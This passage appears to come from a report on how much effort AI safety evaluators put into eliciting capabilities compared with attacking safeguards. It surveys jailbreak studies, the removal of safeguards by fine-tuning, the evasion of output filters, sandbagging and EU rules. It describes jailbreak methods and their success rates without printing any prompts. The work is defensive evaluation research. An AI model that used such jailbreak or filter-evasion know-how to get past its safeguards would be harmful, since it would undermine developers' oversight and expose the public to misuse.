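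Claude Fable 5 had a similar history. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted access to it on 12 June, three days after its release, because of a hacking jailbreak, and Anthropic made it available again on 1 July with the problem addressed. FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later. Both models that held up in FAR.AI's test had therefore already faced harder attacks and been repaired at least once.

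### Can refusal tests get more effort than capability tests?

For the best-defended models, testers may now put more effort into attacking safeguards than into eliciting dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's automated attacker gets up to 400 calls per goal, and participants in Gray Swan's contest sent an average of about 220,000 messages per model, but Claude Mythos 5.1 had five attempts at each flaw in ExploitBench.

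Counting attempts exaggerates the difference in effort between refusal tests and capability evaluations, because an attempt at a hacking task uses far more computing than an attempt to get past a refusal. The two kinds of test can cost about the same. FAR.AI's random search against Grok cost about $3,650. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550, at the roughly $10 AISI reported for a long attempt. Neither figure includes staff time, which may be the larger expense in both cases.

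The imbalance probably does run the other way for biology at Anthropic and OpenAI, where safeguards have been tested harder than capabilities. Both companies have spent more than a year building layered safeguards, and outside teams have attacked them repeatedly. The companies' capability tests have had smaller limits, such as the one to two million tokens that Anthropic allowed for designing RNA. Dividing effort this way makes sense where the company already assumes the model is dangerous, but it is harder to justify where the company still claims the model lacks some more serious ability.

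A system can be heavily tested overall and still have parts that are tested too little. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. It then had one week with the updated versions before its final report on 13 November, and it had to cover both capabilities and safeguards in that time. Even so, it found weak refusals that OpenAI later fixed, which suggests that OpenAI's own testing had not covered the affected configuration well enough.

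Other companies appear to have done much less. FAR.AI spent only a few thousand dollars on a random search that found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The developer either had not searched that far before release or had found similar weaknesses and released the model anyway. For such a model, a high refusal score on plain requests is still misleading, whatever its capability tests show.

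## Does unequal effort change the verdict on a model?

A score that is too low changes the verdict on a model only if it falls below a threshold and the true score is above it. A developer that underestimates a capability by 20 points will still make the right decision if the true score is also below the threshold. To find out how often unequal effort leads to a wrong decision, researchers have to measure ability and compliance in the same model. A few studies do this, but most of them put more effort into one measurement than the other.

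### Two tests and four verdicts

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test every model before and after adding safeguards. The test without safeguards gives an idea of what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model, fine-tuning it or stealing its weights. The test with safeguards shows how often the safeguards fail. The two results together lead to one of four verdicts.

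| Dangerous ability | Complies with harmful requests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | Rarely | Probably safe to release, even with open weights |
| No | Often | May be safe to release, but the next model will need better safeguards |
| Yes | Rarely | May be safe on the company's own servers if the weights are secure |
| Yes | Often | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports in early 2025, only OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results for both tests. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but had not reported how often they still refused or how the models did on the same tests with safeguards on. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards, even though customers could fine-tune the model on any data. Meta summed up its weapons testing of Llama 3.1 in one sentence. Anthropic's 2026 system cards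 now cover both tests.

The FAR.AI team then applied its scheme to four models that companies have since replaced. It measured ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Models almost never refuse these questions because they are fairly harmless, so the team could use the released models. To measure compliance, it had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

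GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the harmful requests, while the other three models complied with 10–15%. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues set thresholds of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary. By those thresholds, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, o1 might be safe on OpenAI's servers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with open weights.

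Effort in this study was roughly equal but low on both sides. The team asked plain questions, without tools or disguises, and did not search for jailbreaks.

### How far does a score have to move?

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored five points, or about 20 questions, below the accuracy threshold. If better elicitation had closed that gap, the verdict would have changed from possibly safe with open weights to safe only if Anthropic kept the weights secure. The margin on compliance was even smaller. Claude complied with about six of the 39 requests (15%), and two more would have put it over the 20% threshold. With so few requests, the team could not have been confident that the true rate was below the threshold. Modest gains in both accuracy and compliance would have moved Claude from the best verdict to the worst.

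Extra effort would probably have drawn out those two answers, since models complied with disguised requests far more often in Kumar and colleagues' tests. It is less certain that extra effort would have gained the 20 extra chemistry questions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that prompting later Claude models to reason raised their scores on WMDP's biology questions by only about one point on average. Those questions mostly test recall, and reasoning can't help a model recall facts it never learned. The same prompts added 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that need more reasoning.

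Extra effort would not have changed the verdict on GPT-4o, which was already the worst possible. o1 was above the accuracy threshold, so only extra effort on the refusal tests could have changed its verdict. Unequal effort is therefore most likely to cause a wrong decision when the model scores just below a threshold on the test that received too little effort.

Moving the threshold has the same effect on a verdict as an error in the score. If 80% accuracy were acceptable, all four models would count as lacking the dangerous ability, and even GPT-4o might be safe to release. These thresholds do not correspond to actual harm, so nobody can use them to tell how many real verdicts are wrong.

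### Multiplying ability by compliance

A single number can replace the four categories. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) multiply a model's accuracy on WMDP by the share of harmful requests it complies with, and call the product its effective dangerous capability. They calculate it for an open-weight model as released and again after removing the safeguards. The difference is the safety gap.

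Suppose a large model answers 70% of the questions correctly and a small one 40%, and both comply with 10% of harmful requests. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives similar scores of 7% and 4%. If an attacker raises both models' compliance to 95%, the scores become about 67% and 38%, so the gap between the scores before and after the attack is wider for the large model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that this gap widened with model size in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

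The product is a rough guide, as they acknowledge, because accuracy and compliance are measured on different questions. Guessing also raises it. A model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score 25%, since each WMDP question has four options.

This study put much more effort into removing refusals than into eliciting capabilities. The team removed safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by editing the weights directly. Both methods are about as strong as an attack on refusals can be. To measure capability, the team recorded only the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, with no reasoning or tools.

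### Refusals, blocked replies and harmful answers

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate models' own refusals from blocks by outer filters in 12 commercial models. Each model first answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry. It then faced 298 scenarios in which an automated attacker pressed for dangerous help over five turns, adapting to each reply. Last, it received 200 open-ended technical requests, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how useful it would be to someone planning harm.

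Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Claude scored 89.9 out of 100 for resisting the attacker and DeepSeek scored 60.2. Part of Claude's lead came from blank replies, which counted as refusals and occurred in 68% of its turns. Jin and colleagues attribute the blanks to filters outside the model because the blanks arrived without an error message, though outsiders cannot confirm this. Claude Opus 4 scored 72.8 in scenarios with at least one visible reply. Claude Opus 4.5 also returned many blanks, but the same restriction lowered its score only from 99.6 to 98.7.

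For the open-ended requests, the expected harm is

(1 − R) × H

where R is the share of requests that got no answer and H is the average severity of the answers that the model did give. The table shows the result for five models. The first calculation counts blanks as refusals. The second assumes that without the filter the model would have answered those requests as harmfully as it answered the others.

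| Model | Refused in words | Blank | Severity of answers | Expected harm, blanks as refusals | Expected harm, blanks as answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.5% | 19.5% | 75.7 | 58.3 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 17.0% | 78.0 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 3.0% | 72.8 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.5% | 8.0% | 77.1 | 69.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

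Claude Opus 4.5 has the lowest expected harm of all 12 models when blank responses are counted as refusals. If they are counted as answers, its expected harm is higher than that of GPT-5.5 and even GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.8 becomes the worst of these five. The second calculation is closer to what an attacker would get after evading the filter or stealing the weights, but it may overstate the harm because the model itself might have refused some of the blocked requests.

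The severity scores are better for ranking models than for judging how dangerous they are. On a sample of 50 answers, the judge's scores averaged 18 points higher than those of three human experts. Many of the 200 requests came from existing tests of laboratory safety and protocols, so answering them is not always a failure.

Jin and colleagues put more effort into testing refusal than knowledge. They used five turns of adaptive attack for each scenario but only one direct question for each item of knowledge. They also ran a small hacking trial with three older models, which all scored at least 98.7% on multiple-choice questions but only 32 to 61 out of 100 for resistance. The multiple-choice questions were too easy to show whether a model could carry out an attack.

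### When a weak model looks harmful

Too little attention to capability can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks, then sent them 1,840 harmful requests. A Qwen model trained to answer school science questions with a single letter began to answer harmful requests that way too. The automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter would not help an attacker.

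In the version of that model with the best science score, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% to 49%. Much of the increase probably came from meaningless replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a model's answers are coherent before interpreting its safety score. The choice of requests also mattered. After training on school maths, a Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

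This study put more effort into eliciting capabilities than into testing refusals. The team trained each model on the task itself and compared several training settings, but sent the harmful requests without searching for jailbreaks. The team also tested only harmless capabilities, such as school science, so the results do not show how much dangerous help the models could give.

### A study that comes close to varying both

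None of these studies varies effort on both sides and then counts how often an attacker gets a correct answer to a harmful request. They show that unequal effort could change a verdict, but not how often it has.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic come closest to answering this question. They combined 28 jailbreaks with ten ways of prompting for a good answer, and tested Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. The questions were harmless, so the models would also answer them without a jailbreak, which gave the team a baseline.

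On GPQA Diamond, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56% when asked for an immediate answer and 86% with the best of the ten prompts. Its average across jailbreaks, using the best prompt for each, was 71%, or 87% with its reasoning set to the maximum. An attacker who got past the safeguards and prompted the model well could therefore do better than a developer who had full access but asked for immediate answers.

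The study is still not a full test. The team varied prompts and reasoning when measuring capability, but did not compare tools or fine-tuning. They also measured how well the jailbreaks evaded Anthropic's filters in a separate experiment that used 25 harmful biology requests.

### What if the developer assumes the model is dangerous?

When a developer assumes a model has a dangerous capability and relies on safeguards, as Anthropic did for CB-1, under-elicitation cannot change the verdict on that threshold. Bowen and colleagues discuss a broader version of this argument, in which a developer needs only one sound case for safety and can stop testing once it has one.

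The argument does not cover thresholds where the developer still relies on a rule-out claim, as Anthropic does for CB-2.

A developer that assumes its model has a dangerous capability still needs to know how strong the safeguards should be. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse the model and the safeguards stop 99% of them. If each of the ten who get through has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of disasters is 0.01. If the chance is one in ten, the expected number is one. The assumption that the model is "dangerous" fits both cases, but the same safeguards might be adequate in the first and far too weak in the second.

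Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help developers plan. Results from testing a model without safeguards show how much damage it could do if stolen, which helps developers decide how much to spend on protecting its weights. Refusal tests are useful even for a model that is not dangerous, because the next model may be dangerous.

If the developer assumes that the model has the capability, the verdict depends entirely on the safeguards. Too little effort in the refusal tests is then more serious, because the developer can no longer argue separately that the model is incapable.

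### Do jailbreaks make answers worse?

Multiplying the two rates overstates the risk if a jailbroken model gives worse answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss of ability. Instructions for building a weapon are hard to mark, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated

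jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

where A₀ is the original model's accuracy and A₁ is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% has a tax of 50%.

Nikolić and colleagues found that one jailbreak cut accuracy on maths questions by as much as 92%, while some others barely reduced it. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost, so a tester who counted only successful jailbreaks could greatly overestimate the useful help an attacker would get. Larger Llama models generally lost as much accuracy as smaller ones.

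More recent evidence suggests that the most capable models lose much less. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. The two studies used different models and mostly different jailbreaks, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

An attacker would also choose a jailbreak that works, and most of the 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's current filters. The best was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method from AISI. It got 92–100% of the harmful biology requests past the filters and reduced the ability of Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by only 2%. The next best got 84% of the requests past the filters on two of the three models and reduced ability by 10–14%.

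Jailbreaks reduced performance more on harder tasks. In an early test on biology tasks that required a model to use tools and delegate work to copies of itself, nine jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues had not fully adapted the jailbreaks to this kind of task, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance.

These losses are small compared with the errors from too little testing. In the earlier example, the persistent attacker had a 25% chance of success, while one attempt on each side gave an estimate of 0.05%. A 7.7% loss of ability lowers the 25% to about 24%, and a 40% loss lowers it to about 17%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers count on a loss of ability only if they have tested the specific model, jailbreak and task.

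### Can testers try too hard?

Testers can also have more skill and resources than the attacker they are meant to represent. A team with a helpful-only model, expert prompts and 50 million tokens per attempt may get results that no lone novice could. If the developer assumes a novice could get the same results, it may withhold a useful model or add filters that block legitimate work.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring what real people gain from a model. One group works with ordinary tools such as web search, another also has the model, and the model attempts the same tasks alone. The uplift is

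U = (performance with the model) / (performance without it)

so if 2% of people complete a task without the model and 10% with it, U is 5. The ratio does not show the size of the risk, since a rise from 0.02% to 0.1% also gives 5.

Studies with people can also under-elicit a model's capabilities. Participants who are new to the model or have a poor interface may gain little from it, even though a practised user would gain a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide in advance how much training, software, computing and fine-tuning participants will have, and to vary these where they can. They also recommend samples large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

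Strong elicitation is still a useful first step, because if a well-resourced team cannot get dangerous help from a model, the developer can usually avoid an expensive study with human participants. If the team succeeds, the developer has to find out whether the people it worries about could too. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that testers report compliance, the severity of the answers and the cost of the attack separately, and plot successes against the number of attempts. A reader could then find the point on the curve that matches a realistic attacker.

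The table shows how the likely error depends on where a developer puts its effort.

| Effort on capability | Effort on safeguards | Error it risks | Possible wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Underestimates both what the model can do and how often its safeguards fail | Releases a dangerous model as both incapable and well protected |
| High | Low | Recognises the danger but overestimates the safeguards | Relies on refusals that a persistent attacker can get past |
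| Low | High | Knows how often the safeguards fail but underestimates the harm when they do | Dismisses successful jailbreaks as harmless, or publishes the weights |
| High | High | Overstates the risk if no real attacker could match the effort | Withholds a useful model or blocks legitimate requests |

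## How could elicitation effort be standardised?

A developer could avoid many of these errors by deciding before testing how hard testers will try, and by basing the budgets for capability and refusal tests on the same attacker. Each existing proposal standardises only the method testers follow, the budget they spend, the details they report or the result a model must achieve. Most also cover only one of the two kinds of test.

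### Fixing the method

AISI has a checklist for its researchers to follow when they run an elicitation experiment. They choose a baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might raise the score. They also report techniques that did not work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI's description mentions no minimum number of tokens or hours, and it says that norms for the more creative parts of the work are still developing. Two careful teams could therefore follow the checklist and put in very different amounts of effort.

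METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) come closer to providing a stopping rule. Testers sort a model's failures into real and spurious ones. Spurious failures, such as refusals or formatting errors, are those that a modest amount of extra work would fix. A score is more trustworthy once few of them remain. Sorting takes judgement, though, because a model that gives up halfway through a task may lack the ability or may only need a prompt to continue.

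The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, the UK and the US, gives outside testers similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that testers always score different models in the same way, but lets them adapt the prompts to each model when they want to find out the most it can do. Testers should record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Readers could then see whether the last few changes were still raising the score when testing stopped.

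The network's guidance gives detailed instructions for eliciting capabilities but none for attacking safeguards, because it does not cover refusal tests or red-teaming. It also refers readers elsewhere for much of the advice on AI agents.

### Fixing the budget

McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish scores across a range of token budgets and to compare models only at matching budgets. Scores at large budgets show what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and scores at small budgets show what almost anyone could. Published tests often state their limits in turns or hours, so the team converted some of these to tokens by measuring how many tokens its own runs had used when they reached the published limit.

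Matching budgets makes a comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't ensure that testers have elicited either model fully. A model that needs a different scaffold could look weak at every budget.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) instead gave a simulated attacker a fixed amount of computing time and several ways to use it, including more attempts, better prompts and further training. With eight hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, the attacker raised an agent's score on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% over its starting level. Fixing total computing time is more realistic than fixing the number of tokens per attempt, because a real attacker can move resources to whatever works best.

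### Fixing the report

STREAM, the reporting standard that Reed and colleagues applied to three company reports, has three items on elicitation. A report should identify the exact version of the model, state which safeguards were active and how testers adapted to them, and describe the elicitation techniques in enough detail. Under other items, it should also give the number of runs, results under alternative conditions and the findings that would have disproved the company's conclusion.

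STREAM does not set a minimum level of effort. A developer could satisfy the elicitation items by reporting accurately that it had asked each question once, without tools. Readers would at least know to give a low score little weight. STREAM's current version covers only benchmark tests in chemistry and biology. It leaves out red-teaming and studies with human participants.

### Fixing the result

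FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards defines a set of popular jailbreak techniques, and ways of combining them, that a model should withstand. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defences that other developers already use, so a company that fails can't easily argue that the standard is impossible to meet. Passing shows only that a model resists a known set of attacks. The standard is also the same for every model, although models that could help design a weapon need stronger safeguards.

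Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation*, propose paying outsiders to get higher scores from AI models. They opened two hacking competitions to teams using AI agents, and the best AI teams beat most of the human teams. The prizes totalled $7,500, which is cheap compared with employing specialists for months. Prizes are harder to use for biological weapons tests, where the tasks may be too dangerous to share, or for a helpful-only model that a company can't release to the public. If nobody claims a prize, the model may lack the ability or the prize may be too small.

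| Proposal | What it fixes | Capability tests | Safeguard tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's checklist | Method | Yes | No | When to stop |
| METR's guidelines | Method | Yes | No | Which failures are real |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Budget range | Yes | No | Whether the scaffold suits the model |
| Wei and colleagues | Computing time | Yes, for hacking | No | How much human skill to add |
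| STREAM | Reporting | Yes, for chemistry and biology | No | How much effort is enough |
| Minimal Standard for Safeguards | Result | No | Yes | Resistance to new attacks |
| Petrov and Volkov | Reward for a result | Yes, for hacking | No | Whether the prize attracts enough skill |

A developer could combine several of these, for example by using AISI's method, plotting the curve that McFadyen and colleagues recommend and reporting the details in STREAM. It would still have to choose a reference attacker and work out what that attacker could spend on getting past the safeguards.

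### What is legally binding?

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026.

The detail is in a voluntary code. Companies that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show this another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

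The elicitation clause is in Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), and its current text dates from July 2025. Signatories agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. Examples include adjusting inference compute, scaffolds and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Signatories must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the risk, and match the tools and scaffolds they expect people to use with the model.

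Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test safeguards under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks. The breadth and depth of the testing depend on how much the safety case relies on those safeguards. The Code therefore covers both kinds of test and links the effort spent testing safeguards to the developer's safety case, which none of the proposals in the table does.

Under the Code, evaluation teams should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio submitted its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 15 business days after receiving the model. Both periods were shorter than this, but neither proves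 a breach, because 20 days is only an example and a company can also rely on its own tests.

The Code describes a non-state group that might try to steal a model's weights as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It gives no such figures for the misuse attacker that testers have to match. Adding them would let two companies test against the same attacker. Without them, providers have wide discretion, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that their biological evaluations are hard to compare.

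One exemption could also allow under-elicitation. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on a set of light-weight benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often gain more from a large token budget, so two models with equal scores on a short test could differ on a long one. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring that the company know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

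The relevant US standards guidance is not binding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on a first draft of its voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The international network was still citing that draft in July. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) also lists a second draft, from January 2025, on managing the misuse of AI models.

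### Units of effort

A standard budget needs a unit, and each unit in common use leaves out something that matters to an attacker.

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How much the model reads and writes | Human skill, and how much a token costs on different models |
| Calls to the target model | How many chances the provider has to notice an attack | The length of each call, and work done on other computers |
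| Money | What an attacker can afford | Free tools, existing skills and later price changes |
| Expert hours | Human time spent looking for a method | How good the experts are, and tools they built earlier |
| Computing time | Training and automated search | Human ideas, the risk of detection and differences in hardware |

Tokens are the best unit of effort for capability tests, because they are mostly what a model uses up on a long task. Testers have to state which tokens they count, because a limit that counted only the final answers would allow far more work for the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted everything the tested model read, wrote and used for reasoning, but not the tokens used by the judge.

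Calls to the target suit refusal tests better, because each call may alert the provider. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, include this risk in the score itself. Each request scores

max(0, S − c × (K/N)²)

where S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, K is the number of extra calls after the first, N is the maximum number of extra calls, and c sets the size of the penalty. With their choice of c = 0.2, a success on the first call scores 1, a success halfway to the limit scores 0.95 and one at the limit scores 0.8. The average over all requests is the adjusted attack success rate.

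The adjustment can hide how early an attack could have succeeded. One of the three attacks Menon and Cheng tested always used all 20 of its steps, so each of its successes lost the same 20%, even if an early prompt would have worked. The penalty is also arbitrary. With c = 1, a jailbreak found at the limit would score zero, although it would be just as useful to an attacker as one found on the first call. Plotting successes against calls gives the same information without choosing a penalty. Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the ordinary success rate alongside the adjusted one.

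Expert hours are most useful when safeguards are strong enough to defeat simple automated attacks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that AISI's red team spent six hours on one version of ChatGPT, but such a figure is hard to apply to a team with different skills and tools.

No single unit works for both kinds of test. Ten million tokens might cover one long attempt at a hacking task, or 10,000 short attempts at a jailbreak. Equal token budgets would therefore produce either a very small capability test or a huge refusal test. Equal numbers of calls wouldn't be comparable either, because an agent can make hundreds of calls in one attempt at a task. A blocked call also has no consequence in a capability test run with the safeguards off, but a real attacker could lose an account over one.

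Money is the best common unit for adding up costs, since it can cover both computing and staff. But a skilled team can do more with $20,000 than a novice can. A usable standard would describe the attacker's money, time, skill and access once, then convert that description into suitable units for each test.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a developer plans to offer Model X through its own servers and wants to know whether criminals could use it to break into company networks. The developer's reference attacker is a group of three experienced hackers who work full-time for four weeks, or 480 hours in total, and can spend $20,000 on computing. They have public scaffolds and published jailbreaks but not the model's weights. The developer closes an account after 50 blocked requests and assumes the group could open 20 accounts, which allows 1,000 blocked requests.

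The group could spend most of its effort on either the jailbreak or the break-in. The developer can't know which, so in each test it assumes the group uses all its resources. This overstates what the group could do if it attempted both, but it avoids making either test too weak.

| | Capability test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Helpful-only, with no filters | The version customers will use |
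| Task | Break into ten simulated company networks | Find a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of 30 hacking requests |
| Human effort | 480 hours improving prompts and scaffolds on separate practice networks | Three independent teams with 480 hours each |
| Computing | $20,000 for each network | $20,000 for each team |
| Limit on attempts | 500 per network, with up to 50 million tokens each | 1,000 blocked requests per team |
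| Extra advantage for testers | No risk of a closed account | Told which safeguard blocked each request |

The computing budget for the capability test is based on $40 per attempt, so 500 attempts on one network cost $20,000 and testing all ten costs $200,000. A developer that spread $20,000 over the ten networks would match the attacker's total spending but give each network only a tenth of the effort a real target might face.

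If an hour of expert work costs $150, the capability test costs up to $272,000 and the safeguard test up to $276,000. Despite these similar costs, the capability test could use 250 billion tokens, while the three safeguard teams would use 30 million between them if each made 5,000 calls of 2,000 tokens.

Before testing, the developer writes down what each result will mean. It will treat Model X as capable if the model breaks into two or more networks, and it will delay the release if any team finds a jailbreak that meets the 75% standard.

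Suppose the model breaks into one network on the first attempt, three within 50 attempts and four within 500. None of the teams finds a jailbreak that meets the standard, but one team gets harmful answers to six of the 30 requests after 90 hours. The developer would then report:

- the exact versions tested, the safeguards that were active, and the tools and scaffolds used;
- the number of networks broken into at each number of attempts, with the tokens and money spent;
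- the hours and blocked requests each team used, and the time at which it had its first success;
- every elicitation method tried, including those that failed, and whether the last changes raised the score;
- the error rate of the judge, and the decision rules written before testing.

The conclusion could read:

> With its safeguards off, Model X broke into four of ten simulated networks on a budget of $20,000 per network, so the developer does not claim that the model lacks this ability. Three expert teams, each with the reference attacker's time and money, found no jailbreak that worked on most hacking requests, though one team got harmful answers to six of 30. These results support release on the developer's own servers with the tested safeguards, but they do not cover stolen weights, better-resourced attackers or methods published since the tests. The developer will repeat the tests in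 six months, or sooner if a major new jailbreak appears.

This is more cautious than "Model X is safe", partly because three failed attacks are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a team like the reference attacker has probability q of finding a good jailbreak. Three independent teams would then all fail with probability (1 − q)³, which is below 5% only when q is above about 63%. By the usual 95% standard, three failures therefore rule out only values of q above about 63%. A single team's failure would rule out only values above 95%, and the developer would need 59 teams to fail to rule out values above 5%.

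The same calculation applies to a rule-out claim. Even if Model X had failed on all ten networks, the attacker's chance of success on one network could still have been as high as 26%, assuming the networks were equally hard and typical of real targets. The EU Code's minimum requirement of matching the attacker is therefore a weak basis for ruling anything out.

Running dozens of matched tests is impractical, so developers have to give testers advantages that attackers lack. In the example, the teams learned which safeguard had blocked them. If a model kept failing a capability test, the developer could fine-tune it on practice networks or give it the first steps of the attack. Failure despite this help would be evidence that a real attacker is less likely to succeed, although the formula can't quantify how much less likely.

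### Would a fixed budget go out of date?

A budget stated in tokens would soon be outdated. Prices fall and newer models make better use of long attempts, so a limit that seemed generous one year could be too low the next. The EU Code avoids this by requiring the "state of the art" instead of a number, but companies and regulators can then disagree about what that requires. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked for regular reviews, such as every two years, and guidance from the Commission's AI Office in the meantime. With two years between reviews, a specific limit on tokens or attempts could be outdated well before the next one.

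A budget based on the attacker should stay current for longer. If the cost of an attempt in the worked example fell from $40 to $20, the group's $20,000 would pay for 1,000 attempts instead of 500, and the test would expand without a new rule. The description of the attacker would still need updating as better tools became public. Publishing the full curve also helps, because a later reader can look up the result for a larger budget if the original test covered it.

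### Could developers tune to the standard?

The danger differs between refusal tests and capability tests. A developer that trains its model on a known set of jailbreaks can raise its refusal score without making it much safer against new ones. Training on a known capability test usually raises the capability score and makes the model look more dangerous, so a developer that wants a reassuring result has little reason to do it. Such a developer is more likely to choose a small budget, or to stop testing just before the model starts to succeed.

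A standard should make the elicitation budget public in advance but keep many of the test prompts private. FAR.AI already holds back some of its attacks. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will begin with models that process images and text, so it does not yet solve the problem for tests of hacking or biological weapons.

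### Are strong tests too expensive or too dangerous?

The two tests in the example would cost more than half a million dollars to cover just one attacker and one kind of harm. A large developer could afford this, but many outside testers could not. The international network advises testers to balance thoroughness against cost, and says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

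Testing in stages would save money. A developer that only needs to know whether a model has an ability can stop at the first confirmed success and spend the rest of the budget on safeguards. It needs the full budget mainly to rule out an ability or to estimate how much an attack would cost. A company that finds the full test too expensive can protect the model as if it were dangerous, without claiming to have ruled out the ability.

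More effort also increases the physical and digital risks of testing. An agent with more time, more tools and no safeguards has more opportunities to cause real damage, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. A standard that required only a large budget could lead testers to run unsafe experiments. The standard would also have to require sealed environments, live monitoring and a way to stop a run, and include their cost in the budget.

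### Do published methods help attackers?

Criminals can use a working jailbreak or a good hacking scaffold as soon as it is public. But most of what readers need to know about effort, such as the number of attempts, the hours worked and how results changed with effort, would give an attacker little practical help. Developers can publish this information and withhold the prompts and code.

Existing standards already let companies withhold sensitive details. Under STREAM, a company that leaves them out can still meet a criterion if a third party attests to them. The EU Code lets companies remove sensitive material from the summaries they publish, while the AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the evaluations. But outsiders can't judge the quality of a method they can't see. A reported 480 hours of work could come from an excellent red team or from one that kept repeating the same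 poor idea, so someone independent has to look at the work itself.

### Who could check the effort?

Outside testers usually see a finished model for a few days or weeks. They can repeat some tests, but they can't see how many configurations the company tried, which runs it threw away or whether it chose the budget after seeing the results. Someone with access to the company's internal records could check all of this.

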